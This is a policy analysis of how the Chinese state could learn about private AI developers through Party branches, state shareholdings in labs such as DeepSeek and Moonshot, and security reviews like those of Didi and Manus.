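The study has limits. None of the four companies is an AI lab, a local institute arranged the visits, and the subject was too sensitive for the researchers to record the interviews. Managers also had reasons to play down the Party's role. NetEase, for example, has American investors and told them in its 2022 annual report that no member of its board was a Party official. But not all of the managers did so, and CVTE's Party secretary readily described a large, active Party organisation.

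The study's wider sample of company charters shows a similar spread. About half of China's listed private companies had written the Party into their charters by 2022. Of those, 82% used the standard wording from the Company Law, and the rest gave the Party broader powers.

### How reports travel upward

An internet company's Party branch reports to a local Party committee for the internet industry. Every province has one of these committees, as did nearly 80% of prefecture-level cities by 2021. Ma explains that the director of the local cyberspace office leads the committee. The committee is overseen by a second committee, under the Party's personnel department, and can also receive instructions from the local propaganda department. In 2023 the Party added a Social Work Department to coordinate Party-building in private companies.

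The CAC's local offices therefore have two possible sources of information about a company. An official in Hangzhou or Shanghai could read the company's model filing and then ask its Party secretary whether anything had been left out. Whether officials do this is unknown. Central Party bodies have no direct contact with the industry committees, according to Ma, so information from a lab's branch would have to pass through local officials to reach Beijing.

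Ma says branches help local officials follow content moderation, the hiring of editorial staff, investment plans, and employees' opinions and grievances. The branch secretary also passes on the company's own complaints, such as trouble hiring or unfair competition. Nearly all of this concerns people, money and plans, and Ma does not list model capabilities. Investment plans could reveal something about computing power if a company was about to spend heavily on chips.

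The officials who receive information from these Party organisations are unlikely to be AI experts. Tongzhou, a district of Beijing, had 1,106 Party organisations in new kinds of companies and social groups in June 2026, according to *北京通州区新兴领域“两个覆盖”提质效* (2026), a report from the Party's personnel newspaper. The district recruits part-time instructors from government offices and neighbourhood staff, and each looks after up to 15 organisations. They learn about Party procedure, industrial policy and services for companies. In one campaign to help businesses, officials had made 66 company visits and solved 17 problems. An instructor might hear that a start-up was losing staff or running out of money, but probably couldn't tell whether its new model was a breakthrough.

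The district's officials also checked a list of 2,618 private firms and found that 228 had moved away, closed or deregistered.

### How many companies have one

Official figures in Koss (2021), a study of the Party's local organisation, show that the share of private companies with a Party organisation rose from 21% in 2010 to 73% in 2017. For internet companies, the best count is Ma's. Ma searched company websites and news reports for the top 100 companies in a 2020 ranking and found Party organisations at 87. Excluding 11 state-owned companies, the figure was 76 of 89.

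The most recent figure for the sector comes from the finance site CFi, whose *全面从严治党深化 新兴领域党建加速落地* (2026) put coverage at 76% of internet companies in November 2026. It is also the least reliable figure, because CFi neither gave a source nor defined an internet company, and is best treated as a rough estimate.

| Share with a Party organisation | Companies counted | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
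| 1.5% (end of 1999) | 1.58 million private companies | The Party's Organisation Department |
| 73% (2017) | Private companies | Koss |
| 92% (2020) | The 500 largest private companies | A survey co-hosted by the Party's United Front Department |
| 85% (2020 ranking) | 89 private firms among the top 100 internet companies | Ma's count |
| 100% (by 2021) | 722 internet companies that officials class as important | Official figures, cited by Ma |
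| 76% (November 2026) | Internet companies, undefined | CFi, an estimate |

None of these figures is specific to AI developers. They also count organisations whether or not they are active, and earlier research found many inactive branches.

Wu Hansheng (2026), in *增强党在新兴领域号召力凝聚力影响力*, an article in the Party newspaper People's Daily, concedes that the Party's coverage of emerging sectors is not complete or effective enough. A Central Committee resolution in October 2026 promised to widen and deepen that coverage. AI labs are only a small part of this campaign. It also covers trade associations and about 84 million people in new kinds of work, such as couriers and ride-hailing drivers, according to Xinhua's *CPC to promote Party building in emerging sectors* (2026).

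### What is known about the AI developers

The older and larger companies have the best-documented Party organisations. Johnson (2023), in *The CCP Absorbs China’s Private Sector*, describes complex ones at Alibaba and its finance affiliate Ant, which investor documents rarely disclose. For the newer labs there is almost nothing:

| Company | What is documented |
|---|---|
| Alibaba | A branch since 2000, and 3,300 Party members by 2018, according to Ma |
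| Baidu | A branch since 2005, which became a committee in 2011 |
| Tencent | Ma found an organisation at each of the top 30 internet companies, which presumably include Tencent, but gives no details |
| ByteDance | Johnson links its conduct to the presence of Party organisations but calls its structure opaque |
| StepFun | An employee who oversees Party affairs |
| DeepSeek, Zhipu, Moonshot, MiniMax | No Party organisation clearly documented |

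The four firms in the last row may still have branches. Any of them could easily employ three Party members, and many companies don't advertise their branches: only 18 of the 100 in Ma's sample mentioned Party-building on their websites. Ma's ranking also dates from 2020, before most of today's AI start-ups were prominent.

Ma's results suggest that officials would push hardest on companies that publish content for a mass audience in China. Nearly all of these companies had a Party organisation, even the small ones. The 13 companies with no sign of one mostly sold services to other businesses, though they also included Kunlun Tech, a games company that earned 70% of its revenue abroad. If officials apply the same priorities to AI, the maker of a popular chatbot will come under more pressure than a lab that mainly sells to businesses or foreign customers, even if the lab has the stronger model.

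DeepSeek's documented contacts with the state came through other routes. Its Beijing arm was one of thirty main drafters of a plan for national data security standards in 2023, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Predicting the Next ‘DeepSeek Event’*, and its founder, Liang Wenfeng, spoke at a forum with Premier Li Qiang in January 2025. When the Party secretary of Zhejiang met local technology firms the following month, DeepSeek was absent. Trivium China guessed in *Did DeepSeek turn down a government invite?* (2025) that the company had declined an invitation. If so, even a provincial Party leader could not count on a meeting with the company.

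### An inside source or a way to reach officials

Johnson sees Party organisations as part of a system of control in which the Party uses private companies for whatever it needs, including surveillance and espionage, and enforces its wishes through its own disciplinary body. If so, officials could use a branch as an inside source at any time. Johnson relies on public documents, many of them online, and warns that nobody can independently verify their accuracy. The documents establish that the organisations exist and that companies have served the Party's interests, but they don't show what any branch reported.

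Weibo's experience supports the control view. Under pressure from Party bodies in Beijing, the company set up a Party committee in 2015 and put Party members in content moderation jobs. An equivalent at an AI lab would be to put Party members on the team that trains or evaluates models, but there is no public example of this.

Companies also use their Party branches to get benefits from officials. In early 2020 the internet industry's Party committee in Shenzhen recommended 17 entrepreneurs for seats in legislatures and political advisory bodies. Zhou Hongyi, who runs the security software company 360, has sat on the national advisory body since 2018 and has used his seat to propose digital security services for cities, a field in which 360 would profit. Ma also finds that companies with Party organisations get bank loans more easily.

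StepFun has its offices in Shanghai's AI Tower, where a Party service centre caters to nearly 3,000 researchers, engineers and entrepreneurs. Xinhua's *The Party in action* (2026) reports that the centre negotiated discounts after StepFun employees raised concerns about parking fees and the cost of meals. Xinhua is a state news agency and was promoting the Party's work, so it would be unlikely to say if the centre also gathered information on companies. Even so, staff who help employees with everyday problems will hear a lot about the companies in the building.

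These two uses are compatible. Ma concludes that both sides gain but that the Party gains more, because it can start, change or end the arrangement. Alibaba's Party branch was two decades old when regulators fined the company a record 18.2 billion yuan in 2021, so the connection did not protect it.

For visibility, the access view probably describes private AI firms better. A manager who runs a firm's Party branch can decide what officials hear, and will tend to report what helps the company. The Party may not need a branch to steer such firms. Nye and Sun (2026) argue in *PRC Tech Firms Practice Proactive Alignment* that DeepSeek and Zhipu adopt state priorities before anyone orders them to, because they depend on resources that the state controls. Beijing can learn the general direction of such companies from their public support for official goals, but their dependence on the state also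 gives them a reason to exaggerate that support.

### Has a branch ever reported technical progress?

No Party organisation is publicly known to have told officials about a private lab's unreleased model, a training run or a jump in capability. Internal Party reports are secret, so this could have happened without outsiders hearing of it.

The public record does include other kinds of reporting. In Tongzhou, couriers and similar workers who had joined a neighbourhood scheme passed on 1,920 tips about local problems. The Party can evidently collect information from people it has organised when it asks for things they can easily spot. It could ask engineers for technical news in the same way. However, the security services have their own legal powers to demand help, and an engineer who wanted to inform them would not need a Party branch to do it.

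China's leaders were "seemingly surprised" by their developers' success in early 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *China's AI Policy in the DeepSeek Era* (2025). This suggests that the channel had not worked well, since good reports from inside the labs should have made the leaders less surprised. But DeepSeek may have had no Party branch at the time, or local officials may have received a report and not understood its importance.

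The 2012 guidance allowed higher-level governments to take over supervision of Party-building at influential firms, partly to make it easier to exchange information, and CFi reports that a similar change is now under way for platform companies. If it reaches the AI labs, a branch's reports will pass through fewer local offices on the way to the central leadership, though they will probably still come from one of the company's own managers.

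## State shareholdings, from ByteDance's 1% stake to the fund inside DeepSeek

Chinese law lists documents that a company must show its shareholders, so they depend less on managers' goodwill than Party officials do. State bodies have now invested in at least four of the five leading start-ups, and state-backed funds own 1% of units of ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent. How much the state can learn through a stake depends mostly on where in the company's structure the stake is held, and surprisingly little on its size.

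### What the law lets an owner see

A young private company in China is usually a limited liability company. Article 57 of the 2023 Company Law lets any shareholder in such a company read and copy its charter, shareholder list, minutes of shareholders' meetings, board resolutions and financial reports. The article sets no minimum stake, so an owner with 0.3% can read the same documents as an owner with 30%.

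A shareholder can also ask in writing to see the account books and the vouchers behind them, such as invoices. These would be the most useful papers for an official interested in computing power. A server with eight Nvidia B300 chips cost about 19 million yuan in China by October 2026, according to *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (智东西, 2026), which summarises reporting by the American outlet The Information. If a lab's books showed 10 billion yuan spent on such servers, the official could work out that it had bought roughly 526 of them, or about 4,200 chips, but not what the chips were training.

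The company can refuse this second kind of request if it reasonably suspects an improper purpose, and the shareholder can then sue. In a 2017 interpretation, the Supreme People's Court counted two motives as improper: running a competing business, and passing the information to others in a way that could harm the company. Read literally, the second might let a company refuse a state fund that wants to inspect invoices in order to brief a ministry, though few companies would want to argue that in a Chinese court.

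A company must become a joint-stock company before it can list in Shanghai, and its small shareholders then lose some access to its records. Under Article 110, they can still see the basic documents, but only shareholders who have together held at least 3% of the company for at least 180 days can ask to see its accounting books, unless the charter sets a lower threshold.

Directors see more than shareholders do. The board decides on business plans, investment plans and the appointment of senior managers, so its members receive papers and hear the arguments. An ordinary shareholder can read only the board's resolutions. But the law does not list the documents directors may inspect, and it forbids them to disclose company secrets without authorisation.

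Many investors in Chinese start-ups put money into a limited partnership that owns the shares, and are not themselves shareholders or directors. The Partnership Enterprise Law entitles them to see the partnership's accounts, which may show little more than a single block of shares and its value.

| Position | Documents within reach | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Shareholder, limited liability company | Charter, shareholder list, minutes of shareholders' meetings, board resolutions, financial reports; books and vouchers on request | No record of what the board discussed |
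| Shareholder, joint-stock company | The same basic documents | Books only with a combined 3% held for 180 days |
| Director | Whatever the board receives in order to make decisions | Managers prepare most of it |
| Limited partner in a partnership that owns the shares | The partnership's own accounts | No right to the developer's documents |

These lists include no technical items. An owner learns of a test result or a planned training run only if managers put it before the board, or if it costs enough to stand out in the accounts.

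### Golden shares at ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent

In 2013 the Party proposed "special management shares" for state media organizations that were becoming businesses. The holder of such a share, now usually called a golden share, owns very little of the company but has special rights over it. Officials later applied the idea to private internet platforms. Weibo has told its American investors that a state-owned company holds 1% of one of its Chinese subsidiaries. That shareholder can appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors, who can veto certain content decisions and some future fundraising.

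In April 2021, WangTouZhongWen bought a 1% golden share in Beijing ByteDance Technology, a ByteDance subsidiary since renamed Beijing Douyin Information Service. One of WangTouZhongWen's owners is the China Internet Investment Fund, which the CAC set up with the Ministry of Finance. The other two owners belong to the state broadcaster and the Beijing city government. The stake came with the right to name one of the subsidiary's three directors, and the seat went to Wu Shugang, a CAC official. In January 2023, the Financial Times reported that the state's director also had a say in the subsidiary's business strategy and investment plans.

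The state's seat is on the board of a ByteDance subsidiary that holds Chinese licences for Toutiao and the video app Douyin. ByteDance's parent company, in the Cayman Islands, has a separate board on which the state has no known seat. A research team called Seed develops the models behind Doubao. It isn't public how many of Seed's staff the subsidiary employs, or whether its board discusses their work. The state's director would presumably hear about a model that was about to change Douyin or Toutiao, but might hear nothing about one that researchers were still testing internally.

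The Alibaba stake, which appeared in corporate records in January 2023, is less closely connected to the company's AI work. It covers 1% of Guangzhou Lujiao Information Technology, a digital media unit associated with the UC browser, while Alibaba's cloud business developed the Qwen models. A state-backed fund took 1% of a Tencent subsidiary in October 2023, but no public information links that subsidiary to the teams behind Tencent's Hunyuan models.

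Buying into these subsidiaries made sense if the aim was to supervise news and video content, and content is also what the CAC mostly tests for in chatbots. The subsidiaries seem poorly suited to learning about model research. The ByteDance seat is the best of the three for that purpose, but even there the state's director could do little more than question colleagues who may not know the answers.

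### The first round at DeepSeek

DeepSeek relied on money from its founder Liang Wenfeng's hedge fund and took no outside investment until 2026. That June it raised about 50 billion yuan in a deal that *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure* (Dina, 2026) described as a way of keeping outsiders away from control. Some had speculated that the state's main chip fund would lead the round, but *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) reported that Liang led it with about 20 billion yuan of his own money.

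The investors had to put their money into a partnership that Liang manages, according to The Business Times' *China's DeepSeek closes over 50 billion yuan funding with unusual deal structure* (2026). They received an economic interest but no voting rights, agreed not to sell for five years and did not expect board seats. The one exception was the National AI Industry Investment Fund, a 60 billion yuan state fund, which put 1 billion yuan directly into DeepSeek, with voting rights and no lock-up, according to IT之家's *中国AI行业最大单轮融资* (2026), again citing The Information's sources.

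The corporate registry confirmed the structure in July. The state fund appeared there as a direct shareholder with about 0.28%, next to Liang's partnership with about 8.52%, according to 东方财富网's *DeepSeek首轮融资落地 腾讯、宁德时代、国家人工智能产业基金悉数入股* (2026). The price fits too. An investor's filing implied a valuation of roughly 350 billion yuan, as China Money Network's *DeepSeek Considers Doubling Funding Round to $15 Billion* (2026) notes, and

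0.98 billion ÷ 350 billion = 0.0028, or 0.28%.

That matches the reported 1 billion yuan, allowing for rounding. Jiang's source put the valuation at about 400 billion yuan, but 1 billion would have bought only 0.25% at that valuation, so the lower one fits the registry better.

The fund's 0.28% stake is probably worth more as a source of information than for its vote, which has attracted most of the attention but is too small to outvote anyone. As a direct shareholder in a limited liability company, the fund has full rights under Article 57, including the right to ask to see the books. Tencent invested ten times as much, but its vehicles have no such right because the shareholder on DeepSeek's register is the partnership. Liang's own company manages that partnership, so Tencent would have to ask him to use the partnership's rights to request documents from DeepSeek, which he also runs.

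### The second round and the registry

DeepSeek raised about twice as much in the autumn. The target grew from 50 billion yuan to 100 billion, partly because chips had become so expensive, and the final figure was reportedly 105.5 billion. State-backed investors, who had supplied 2% of the money in June, supplied about 27% this time, according to 智东西's summary of The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding*. China Mobile, China Telecom, the insurer China Life, the investment bank CICC and the broker CITIC Securities took part, and the national AI fund added another 1 billion yuan.

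The registry change became public on 19 November. A second partnership now owns 17.2650% of DeepSeek, according to 智东西's *千亿融资落地！梁文锋隔离个人份额，31家机构入局DeepSeek* (2026). The partnership has 31 outside partners. Liang owns 99% of its managing partner, Hangzhou Chengce, which also manages the first partnership. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) reports that the funding round valued DeepSeek at about 615.5 billion yuan.

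The national AI fund is not among the 31 partners, so it must have invested its second billion yuan some other way. DeepSeek's registered capital rose by 3,471,211 yuan, of which the new partnership subscribed 3,438,974. The remaining 32,237 yuan represents 0.16% of the company, worth about 1 billion yuan at the new valuation, so the fund most likely bought shares directly again. If so, its first stake shrank from 0.28% to 0.23% as DeepSeek issued new shares, and its two stakes total about 0.39%.

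The state's other investors are a step further away. To find how much of DeepSeek each one owns, multiply its share of the partnership by the partnership's share of DeepSeek. For China Mobile, that is 7.6522% × 17.2650% = 1.32%. The partnership shares in this table come from 杨 (2026), in *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地*:

| State-backed investor | Share of the partnership | Share of DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| China Mobile's investment arm | 7.65% | 1.32% |
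| CITIC Securities' investment arm | 7.65% | 1.32% |
| Fund linked to China Life | 4.78% | 0.83% |
| China Telecom | 2.87% | 0.50% |
| Two vehicles linked to CICC | 1.91% | 0.33% |
| Fund linked to the chipmaker SMIC | 1.60% | 0.28% |
| Total | 26.47% | 4.57% |

Including the national fund's second billion, these investors account for 27% of the new capital, which matches The Information's figure. The total is still rough because it counts each vehicle as wholly state-owned, though some may include private money, and leaves out state money in the private funds on the list.

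So state-backed investors own about 5% of DeepSeek, more than ten times the national fund's direct stake. This money apparently bought neither a board seat nor a right to reports. Press accounts of the registry change mention a new shareholder and more capital but no new director. 杨's sources say that DeepSeek gave investors few materials, vetted the names behind the funds and left almost no room to negotiate terms. Liang's share fell from 81.6% to about 67.42%, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek新一轮千亿级融资落地，梁文锋保留绝对控制权* (2026). That is still just over the two-thirds that company law requires to change the charter, not counting the votes of the partnerships he controls.

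Investors did hear from Liang directly. At an online meeting in May, he told them that DeepSeek wanted to do only what would make its models more intelligent, according to Jiang's source. This is information about the lab's plans, but it is very general, and within weeks anyone could read it in the South China Morning Post.

The national fund's better access may not last. DeepSeek is preparing to list on Shanghai's STAR Market, which requires it to become a joint-stock company. The fund's stake would then be far below the 3% needed to inspect the books, so it would need other shareholders to join its request or a charter that set a lower threshold. Nearly all the other shares belong to Liang or to partnerships that Liang's company manages.

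### Following the money at Moonshot

State money is often hidden several layers down in corporate records. An investor's look-through ownership is the share of a company it holds through all the funds and partnerships in between. The calculation is the same as for China Mobile, but with more links. Suppose a city finance bureau owns 40% of an investment fund, the fund owns half of a partnership, and the partnership owns 4% of a lab. The city's look-through ownership of the lab is then 0.40 × 0.50 × 4% = 0.8%. Each link also puts another manager between the city and the lab.

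WireScreen's *Built and Owned* (2026), a report by a company that analyses Chinese corporate records, applied this method to the five start-ups in August 2026. Moonshot gave the most striking result. Its Beijing company has thirteen direct shareholders, including its founder, Yang Zhilin, with 51.8%. None of the thirteen is a government body. When WireScreen followed the funds and partnerships back to their owners, it found eighteen government bodies with 18.1% between them:

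| Owner | Look-through share of Moonshot's Beijing company |
|---|---|
| National Council for Social Security Fund | 7.4% |
| Shenzhen finance bureau | 2.7% |
| State Council's state assets commission | 1.3% |
| Yangzhou city government | 1.0% |
| Shanghai's state assets commission | 0.8% |
| Thirteen other government bodies | 4.9% together |

WireScreen records another 4.5% for state enterprises and 3.6% for government guidance funds, but does not add them to the 18.1%. These figures all cover one company in Beijing. Moonshot also had a holding company abroad, whose shareholders do not appear in Chinese records, so the state's share of the whole group could be quite different.

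Even with 18.1% between them, these owners could hardly act as a bloc. The largest manages pension reserves. Shenzhen and Yangzhou each have money in a fund that invests in Moonshot, and they would need the fund's manager to ask questions on their behalf. Nobody knows whether the eighteen owners have ever shared information with each other, and some may not have known they owned part of an AI lab before WireScreen's count.

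A look-through figure also depends on how far the ownership chain is traced. For DeepSeek after its first round, WireScreen counted only the national fund's 0.28% as state ownership. But 证券时报's *DeepSeek完成首轮融资 多家A股公司间接参股* (2026) found that several of China's big state banks also had an indirect interest, through a national fund for green development. The same report mentions Korrun, a listed luggage maker that owned 0.0114% of DeepSeek. Owners with stakes this small learn about the lab in much the same way as the public.

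### Zhipu, StepFun and MiniMax

Zhipu's state owners are easier to find. Its listing prospectus shows government bodies with 4.9% and Tsinghua University with another 3.5%. Its shares have traded in Hong Kong since January 2026, so the company has to publish regular reports, and rules on inside information restrict what it can tell a favoured shareholder in private. The listing therefore narrows the gap between what the state can learn as an owner and what an American analyst can learn from public filings. Tsinghua may be the exception, since Zhipu grew out of one of its research groups, but any inside knowledge it has probably comes from colleagues who know each other and would exist without the shares.

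StepFun's ownership is less clear. Shanghai state investment vehicles, China Life and Pudong Venture Capital joined its funding round in January 2026, but it became a joint-stock company in April, and WireScreen was still waiting for the new shareholder register in August. The conversion also means that any state investor with less than 3% can no longer inspect the company's books on its own.

WireScreen gives no figure for state ownership of MiniMax, which is listed in Hong Kong through a holding company abroad. Alibaba is MiniMax's largest outside shareholder.

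| Company | State ownership | How its state investors get information |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | About 0.4% directly and 4.6% through the second partnership | One fund has shareholder rights; the rest depend on Liang's partnership |
| Moonshot | 18.1%, all indirect | Through fund managers |
| Zhipu | 4.9%, plus Tsinghua's 3.5% | Mainly public reports |
| StepFun | Not yet known | Depends on the new register |
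| MiniMax | No figure | Mainly public reports |

The DeepSeek figures are for November and leave out any indirect state holdings from the first round. The others are for August.

### Why the state buys in

Of these stakes, the golden shares look most like a way for the state to gain visibility into a lab. A fund that wanted a return would hardly settle for 1% of a licence-holding subsidiary, so the state evidently wanted the seat on the board. The stakes in the start-ups look different.

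State-affiliated investors supplied more than 90% of the capital committed to China's private-equity market in 2025, up from just under 79% in 2021, according to Zerone data cited in *How Beijing became China's biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips* (Chen, 2026). In July 2026 Xi Jinping urged investors to back advanced technology early and for the long term. With this much state capital in the market, a start-up that raises money from ordinary funds will probably end up with some government owners, whether or not any official wanted to watch it. This can easily explain Moonshot's eighteen government owners.

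The national AI fund's position in DeepSeek is harder to explain as industrial policy alone. The fund invested a billion yuan, about 2% of the first round, which DeepSeek could easily have filled without it. Yet it got votes that Tencent, which invested ten times as much, did not. Perhaps officials insisted on having at least one investor with a direct legal relationship to the company. But 杨 reports that one state investor stayed out of the second round because it would not put its money into a holding structure. If the national fund has a similar rule, its direct stake may reflect that rule rather than a wish to see inside DeepSeek. The shareholder register would look the same either way, so only the fund's later behaviour could show which explanation is right.

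Founders may also want state shareholders. DeepSeek had more willing investors than it needed in its second round. It turned away funds that pool individuals' money and preferred government and corporate investors, China Money Network reports. A company whose owners include China Mobile, China Life and a national fund might expect regulators to treat it more favourably, and any agency that harmed it would also harm state assets. No one at DeepSeek has publicly given this as a reason. The company may simply have wanted partners with useful infrastructure, as China Mobile and China Telecom both run large data centres and networks.

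Founders who take state money for protection have a reason to share as little information with the state as they can, since they value being known to have a state investor more than the investor's involvement. DeepSeek's terms seem to fit this pattern. The company accepted far more state money in its second round than in its first and made no visible concessions in return.

### Whether a passive stake reveals research

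The state learns very little from most of these holdings. A limited partner normally learns what its stake is worth, and perhaps gets a few pages on the company's business. Those pages might mention that a new model is coming, but probably not how well it can hack into a network or how much of the lab's research it does. The people who read them manage money and have no obvious reason to send them to the CAC or the Ministry of State Security.

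Financial information has an advantage over the CAC's filings because an outside auditor checks a company's annual accounts. A developer can write its own safety assessment, but would find it harder to hide several billion yuan of server spending. Accounts also cover the whole company, including work that no public product uses, so a careful reader could notice a large training effort before it produced a model. The national AI fund is the only state investor in DeepSeek known to have a legal right to see the company's accounts.

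Whether it has looked is unknown, and the fund says little in public about what it owns. On 19 October 2026 Wei Wei, who heads the science and technology department at MIIT, told a press conference that the fund had invested in a number of high-quality projects, but he did not name them or give amounts (战投观察, *中网投、中移动链长基金、国智投的 AI 项目投资统计*, 2026). An MIIT official speaking for the fund suggests that the ministry could get the fund's reports on DeepSeek if it asked.

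State investors may learn more from doing business with a lab than from owning part of it. If DeepSeek rented computing from China Telecom, the data centre's staff would know how much it used and when, which shareholder reports would not show. CITIC Securities is even better placed, because DeepSeek has reportedly hired it to prepare its listing. CITIC's investment arm also owns about 1.3% of DeepSeek through the partnership. Chinese rules require the bank that sponsors a listing to investigate the company's business, technology and finances, and to keep its working papers for the securities regulator. If the listing goes ahead, CITIC, which is state-backed, will have spent months questioning DeepSeek's managers about subjects on which the other investors received almost no documents.

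## Security reviews: Didi in 2021 and Manus in 2026

Officials who run a national security review can ask a company for much more than the documents that company law lets shareholders request. In 2021 they moved into the offices of the ride-hailing company Didi to get what they wanted. China's two main reviews of this kind are the cybersecurity review, made famous by the Didi case, and the foreign investment review, made famous by the case of Manus, an AI start-up that Beijing forced Meta to give up in 2026.

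### Two reviews and what sets them off

The CAC runs the cybersecurity review with twelve other agencies, including the police and the Ministry of State Security (MSS). Creemers and Webster (2022), in *Translation*, give the current rules in English. An office inside the NDRC, led jointly by the NDRC and the Ministry of Commerce, runs the foreign investment review. The rules for that review took effect in January 2021 and are reproduced in UNCTAD's *Investment Laws Navigator*.

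| | Cybersecurity review | Foreign investment security review |
|---|---|---|
| Who must file | Operators of critical infrastructure buying network products that could affect national security; platforms with over 1 million users' personal data that list abroad | Foreign investors in defence-related fields, or those gaining control of a company in fields such as important internet services or "key technologies" |
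| Can officials start it? | Yes, with approval from the Party's cyberspace commission | Yes, by ordering the parties to file; anyone may suggest a review |
| Time limits, in working days | 10 to decide whether to review, then 45, or 60 in complex cases | 15 to decide whether to review, then 30 |
| Special review | Usually 90 more, extendable | 60 more, extendable |
| Documents | Risk analysis, contracts or listing papers, and anything else needed | Investment plan, statement on national security, and anything else required |
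| Inspecting premises | Not mentioned | Only to check that a company is keeping to the conditions of an approval |
| Reversing a deal | Not mentioned | Yes, even after completion |

Because both document lists are open-ended, officials could ask for a model's test results or training records if they thought these mattered. The company has to cooperate, and the days it spends gathering extra documents don't count towards the time limit. Lying is also riskier than in an algorithm filing, because a foreign investor that uses false documents to get approval can lose that approval and have to sell what it bought.

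The cybersecurity review partly overcomes the divisions between agencies. The CAC has to send its proposed conclusion to the other members, so the MSS, the NDRC and MIIT all receive at least a judgment on the same company. But the rules forbid reviewers to use unpublished material for any other purpose, so an official who came across an impressive unreleased model during a data security review would formally have to not disclose it elsewhere.

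Few AI developers need to file for either review. A lab that raises money in China and lists in Shanghai, as DeepSeek plans to do, doesn't automatically trigger either one. Law firms quoted in TechNode's *Do China's new cybersecurity rules spell the end of overseas IPOs* (2022) thought that a Hong Kong listing would lead to a cybersecurity review only if it posed a security risk, so Zhipu and MiniMax probably didn't have to file for one. Officials can still open a review themselves. JD Supra's *China Issues New Rules on Cybersecurity* says the CAC can presumably do this for any entity whose data processing, products or services could affect national security.

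### Officials move into Didi

Didi listed its shares in New York on 30 June 2021. The CAC opened a cybersecurity review two days later, and on 4 July it ordered app stores to remove Didi's app. On 16 July, officials from seven agencies began working on site at the company. They came from the CAC, the police, the MSS and the authorities for natural resources, transport, tax and market regulation.

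The legal basis was unclear at first. Creemers and Webster note that cybersecurity reviews then dealt mainly with purchases of network products and services, so it was hard to see how a share listing fitted in. The CAC soon published a draft that added the rule about platforms with more than a million users. Even the final version doesn't mention entering a company's premises. Police, tax and security officials have powers of inspection under other laws, which may be one reason so many agencies took part.

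In July 2022 the CAC fined Didi 8.026 billion yuan (about $1.2 billion), and its chief executive and its president 1 million yuan each. The company's fine was about 80,000 times the maximum for a false algorithm filing. The CAC said investigators had questioned people, collected technical evidence and ordered Didi to hand over documents. They found 16 violations, including the collection of nearly 12 million screenshots from users' photo albums and 107 million pieces of passengers' facial recognition data. The CAC also said Didi's data processing had seriously affected national security, but it kept the details secret.

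Investigators almost certainly needed detailed access to Didi's systems to produce those counts. A team with the same access to an AI lab could read its training logs, internal test results and staff messages, none of which appear in filings. The team might not understand what it found, since none of the seven agencies specialises in evaluating AI models.

The CAC dated Didi's earliest violations to June 2015. Regulators had missed or tolerated its practices for six years before the review began, even though Didi was one of the most heavily used apps in China.

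### The duty to help state security

The security services can act without waiting for a review. Under Article 7 of the 2017 National Intelligence Law, all organisations and citizens must support and cooperate with intelligence work in accordance with the law. Other articles let intelligence officers question people, consult files and, with approval, enter restricted places. The Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to give technical support to police and state security bodies that are protecting national security or investigating crimes. Article 35 of the Data Security Law requires organisations to cooperate when those bodies, after a strict approval procedure, collect data for the same purposes.

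Lawyers have argued for years about how far these duties reach. In 2018 Huawei submitted an opinion from the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun to the American telecoms regulator. The firm argued that Chinese law did not let the authorities order Huawei to plant backdoors in its equipment. Donald Clarke, an American scholar of Chinese law, replied that the wording of the statutes mattered little, because a Chinese company cannot realistically resist if the Party and the government insist.

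That argument was mostly about spying on foreigners. There is less room for doubt when the MSS asks a lab in Hangzhou about its own model, because the request would concern a Chinese company in China, and a model that can break into computer networks is an obvious national security matter. The Data Security Law caps the fine for refusing to hand over data at 500,000 yuan, but a company that depends on the state for licences and chips has much more to lose.

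The Ministry of State Security can almost certainly get information out of an AI developer if it knows what to ask for. There is no public case of it demanding the test results of an unreleased model. But a company that received such a demand would have to keep it secret, so the lack of public cases is weak evidence that there have been none.

### Manus moves to Singapore

Manus makes an AI agent for tasks such as market research or building an app. It relied largely on other companies' models and was never a frontier developer like DeepSeek or Moonshot. Chambers' *Offshore Shell, Onshore Roots*, an analysis by a Chinese disputes lawyer, traces its history. Xiao Hong's company Beijing Butterfly Effect, set up in April 2022, reportedly developed the early version. A Singapore company followed around 2023, and Manus launched in March 2025. The American investment firm Benchmark led a $75 million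 funding round that spring and got a board seat.

In July 2025 Manus announced that it had moved its office from Beijing to Singapore (Fortune, 2026). By December it had 105 employees in Singapore, Tokyo and San Francisco. On 29 December it announced that it was joining Meta, which said that Manus would close its operations in China. Press estimates of the price ranged from $2 billion to $2.5 billion, but the parties never published a figure.

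On 8 January 2026, ten days after the announcement, the commerce ministry said it would assess whether the deal complied with Chinese rules on exports, data transfers and investment. The deal had already closed in December, and Meta had integrated Manus's operations by the time the final order came, according to O'Melveny's *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026).

The NDRC summoned Xiao and the chief scientist, Ji Yichao, to Beijing in March. Bloomberg's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that officials questioned them about possible breaches of the investment rules and then told them not to leave the country.

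The order followed on 27 April. It prohibited foreign investment in "the Manus acquisition project" and told the parties to revoke the deal, according to Xinhua's *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal* (2026). It gave no reasons and didn't name Meta, and the parties had no right of appeal. Morgan Lewis' *The Manus Decision* (2026) calls the order the first publicly confirmed use of this review to unwind a cross-border AI deal.

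An American company had bought a Singaporean one, so Beijing needed a reason to treat the purchase as investment in China. According to Chambers, the most likely reason is that the rules cover "indirect" investment. On this reading, officials saw Manus as one continuous project that had begun in Beijing, regardless of which company now owned it. Zhou (2026), in *The Meta-Manus deal*, also emphasises the Chinese origin of the technology and the team, and suggests that officials worried about losing algorithms, data and skilled people to an American rival. Both accounts are lawyers' reconstructions, because the order gives no reasons.

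### What the reviewers could have learned

The NDRC had nearly four months between the commerce ministry's announcement and the order. It could question the parties and demand further documents under Article 10 of the rules. Chambers argues that officials normally talk to a company before they prohibit a deal, and that the order probably followed a failed negotiation. The March meeting fits this account.

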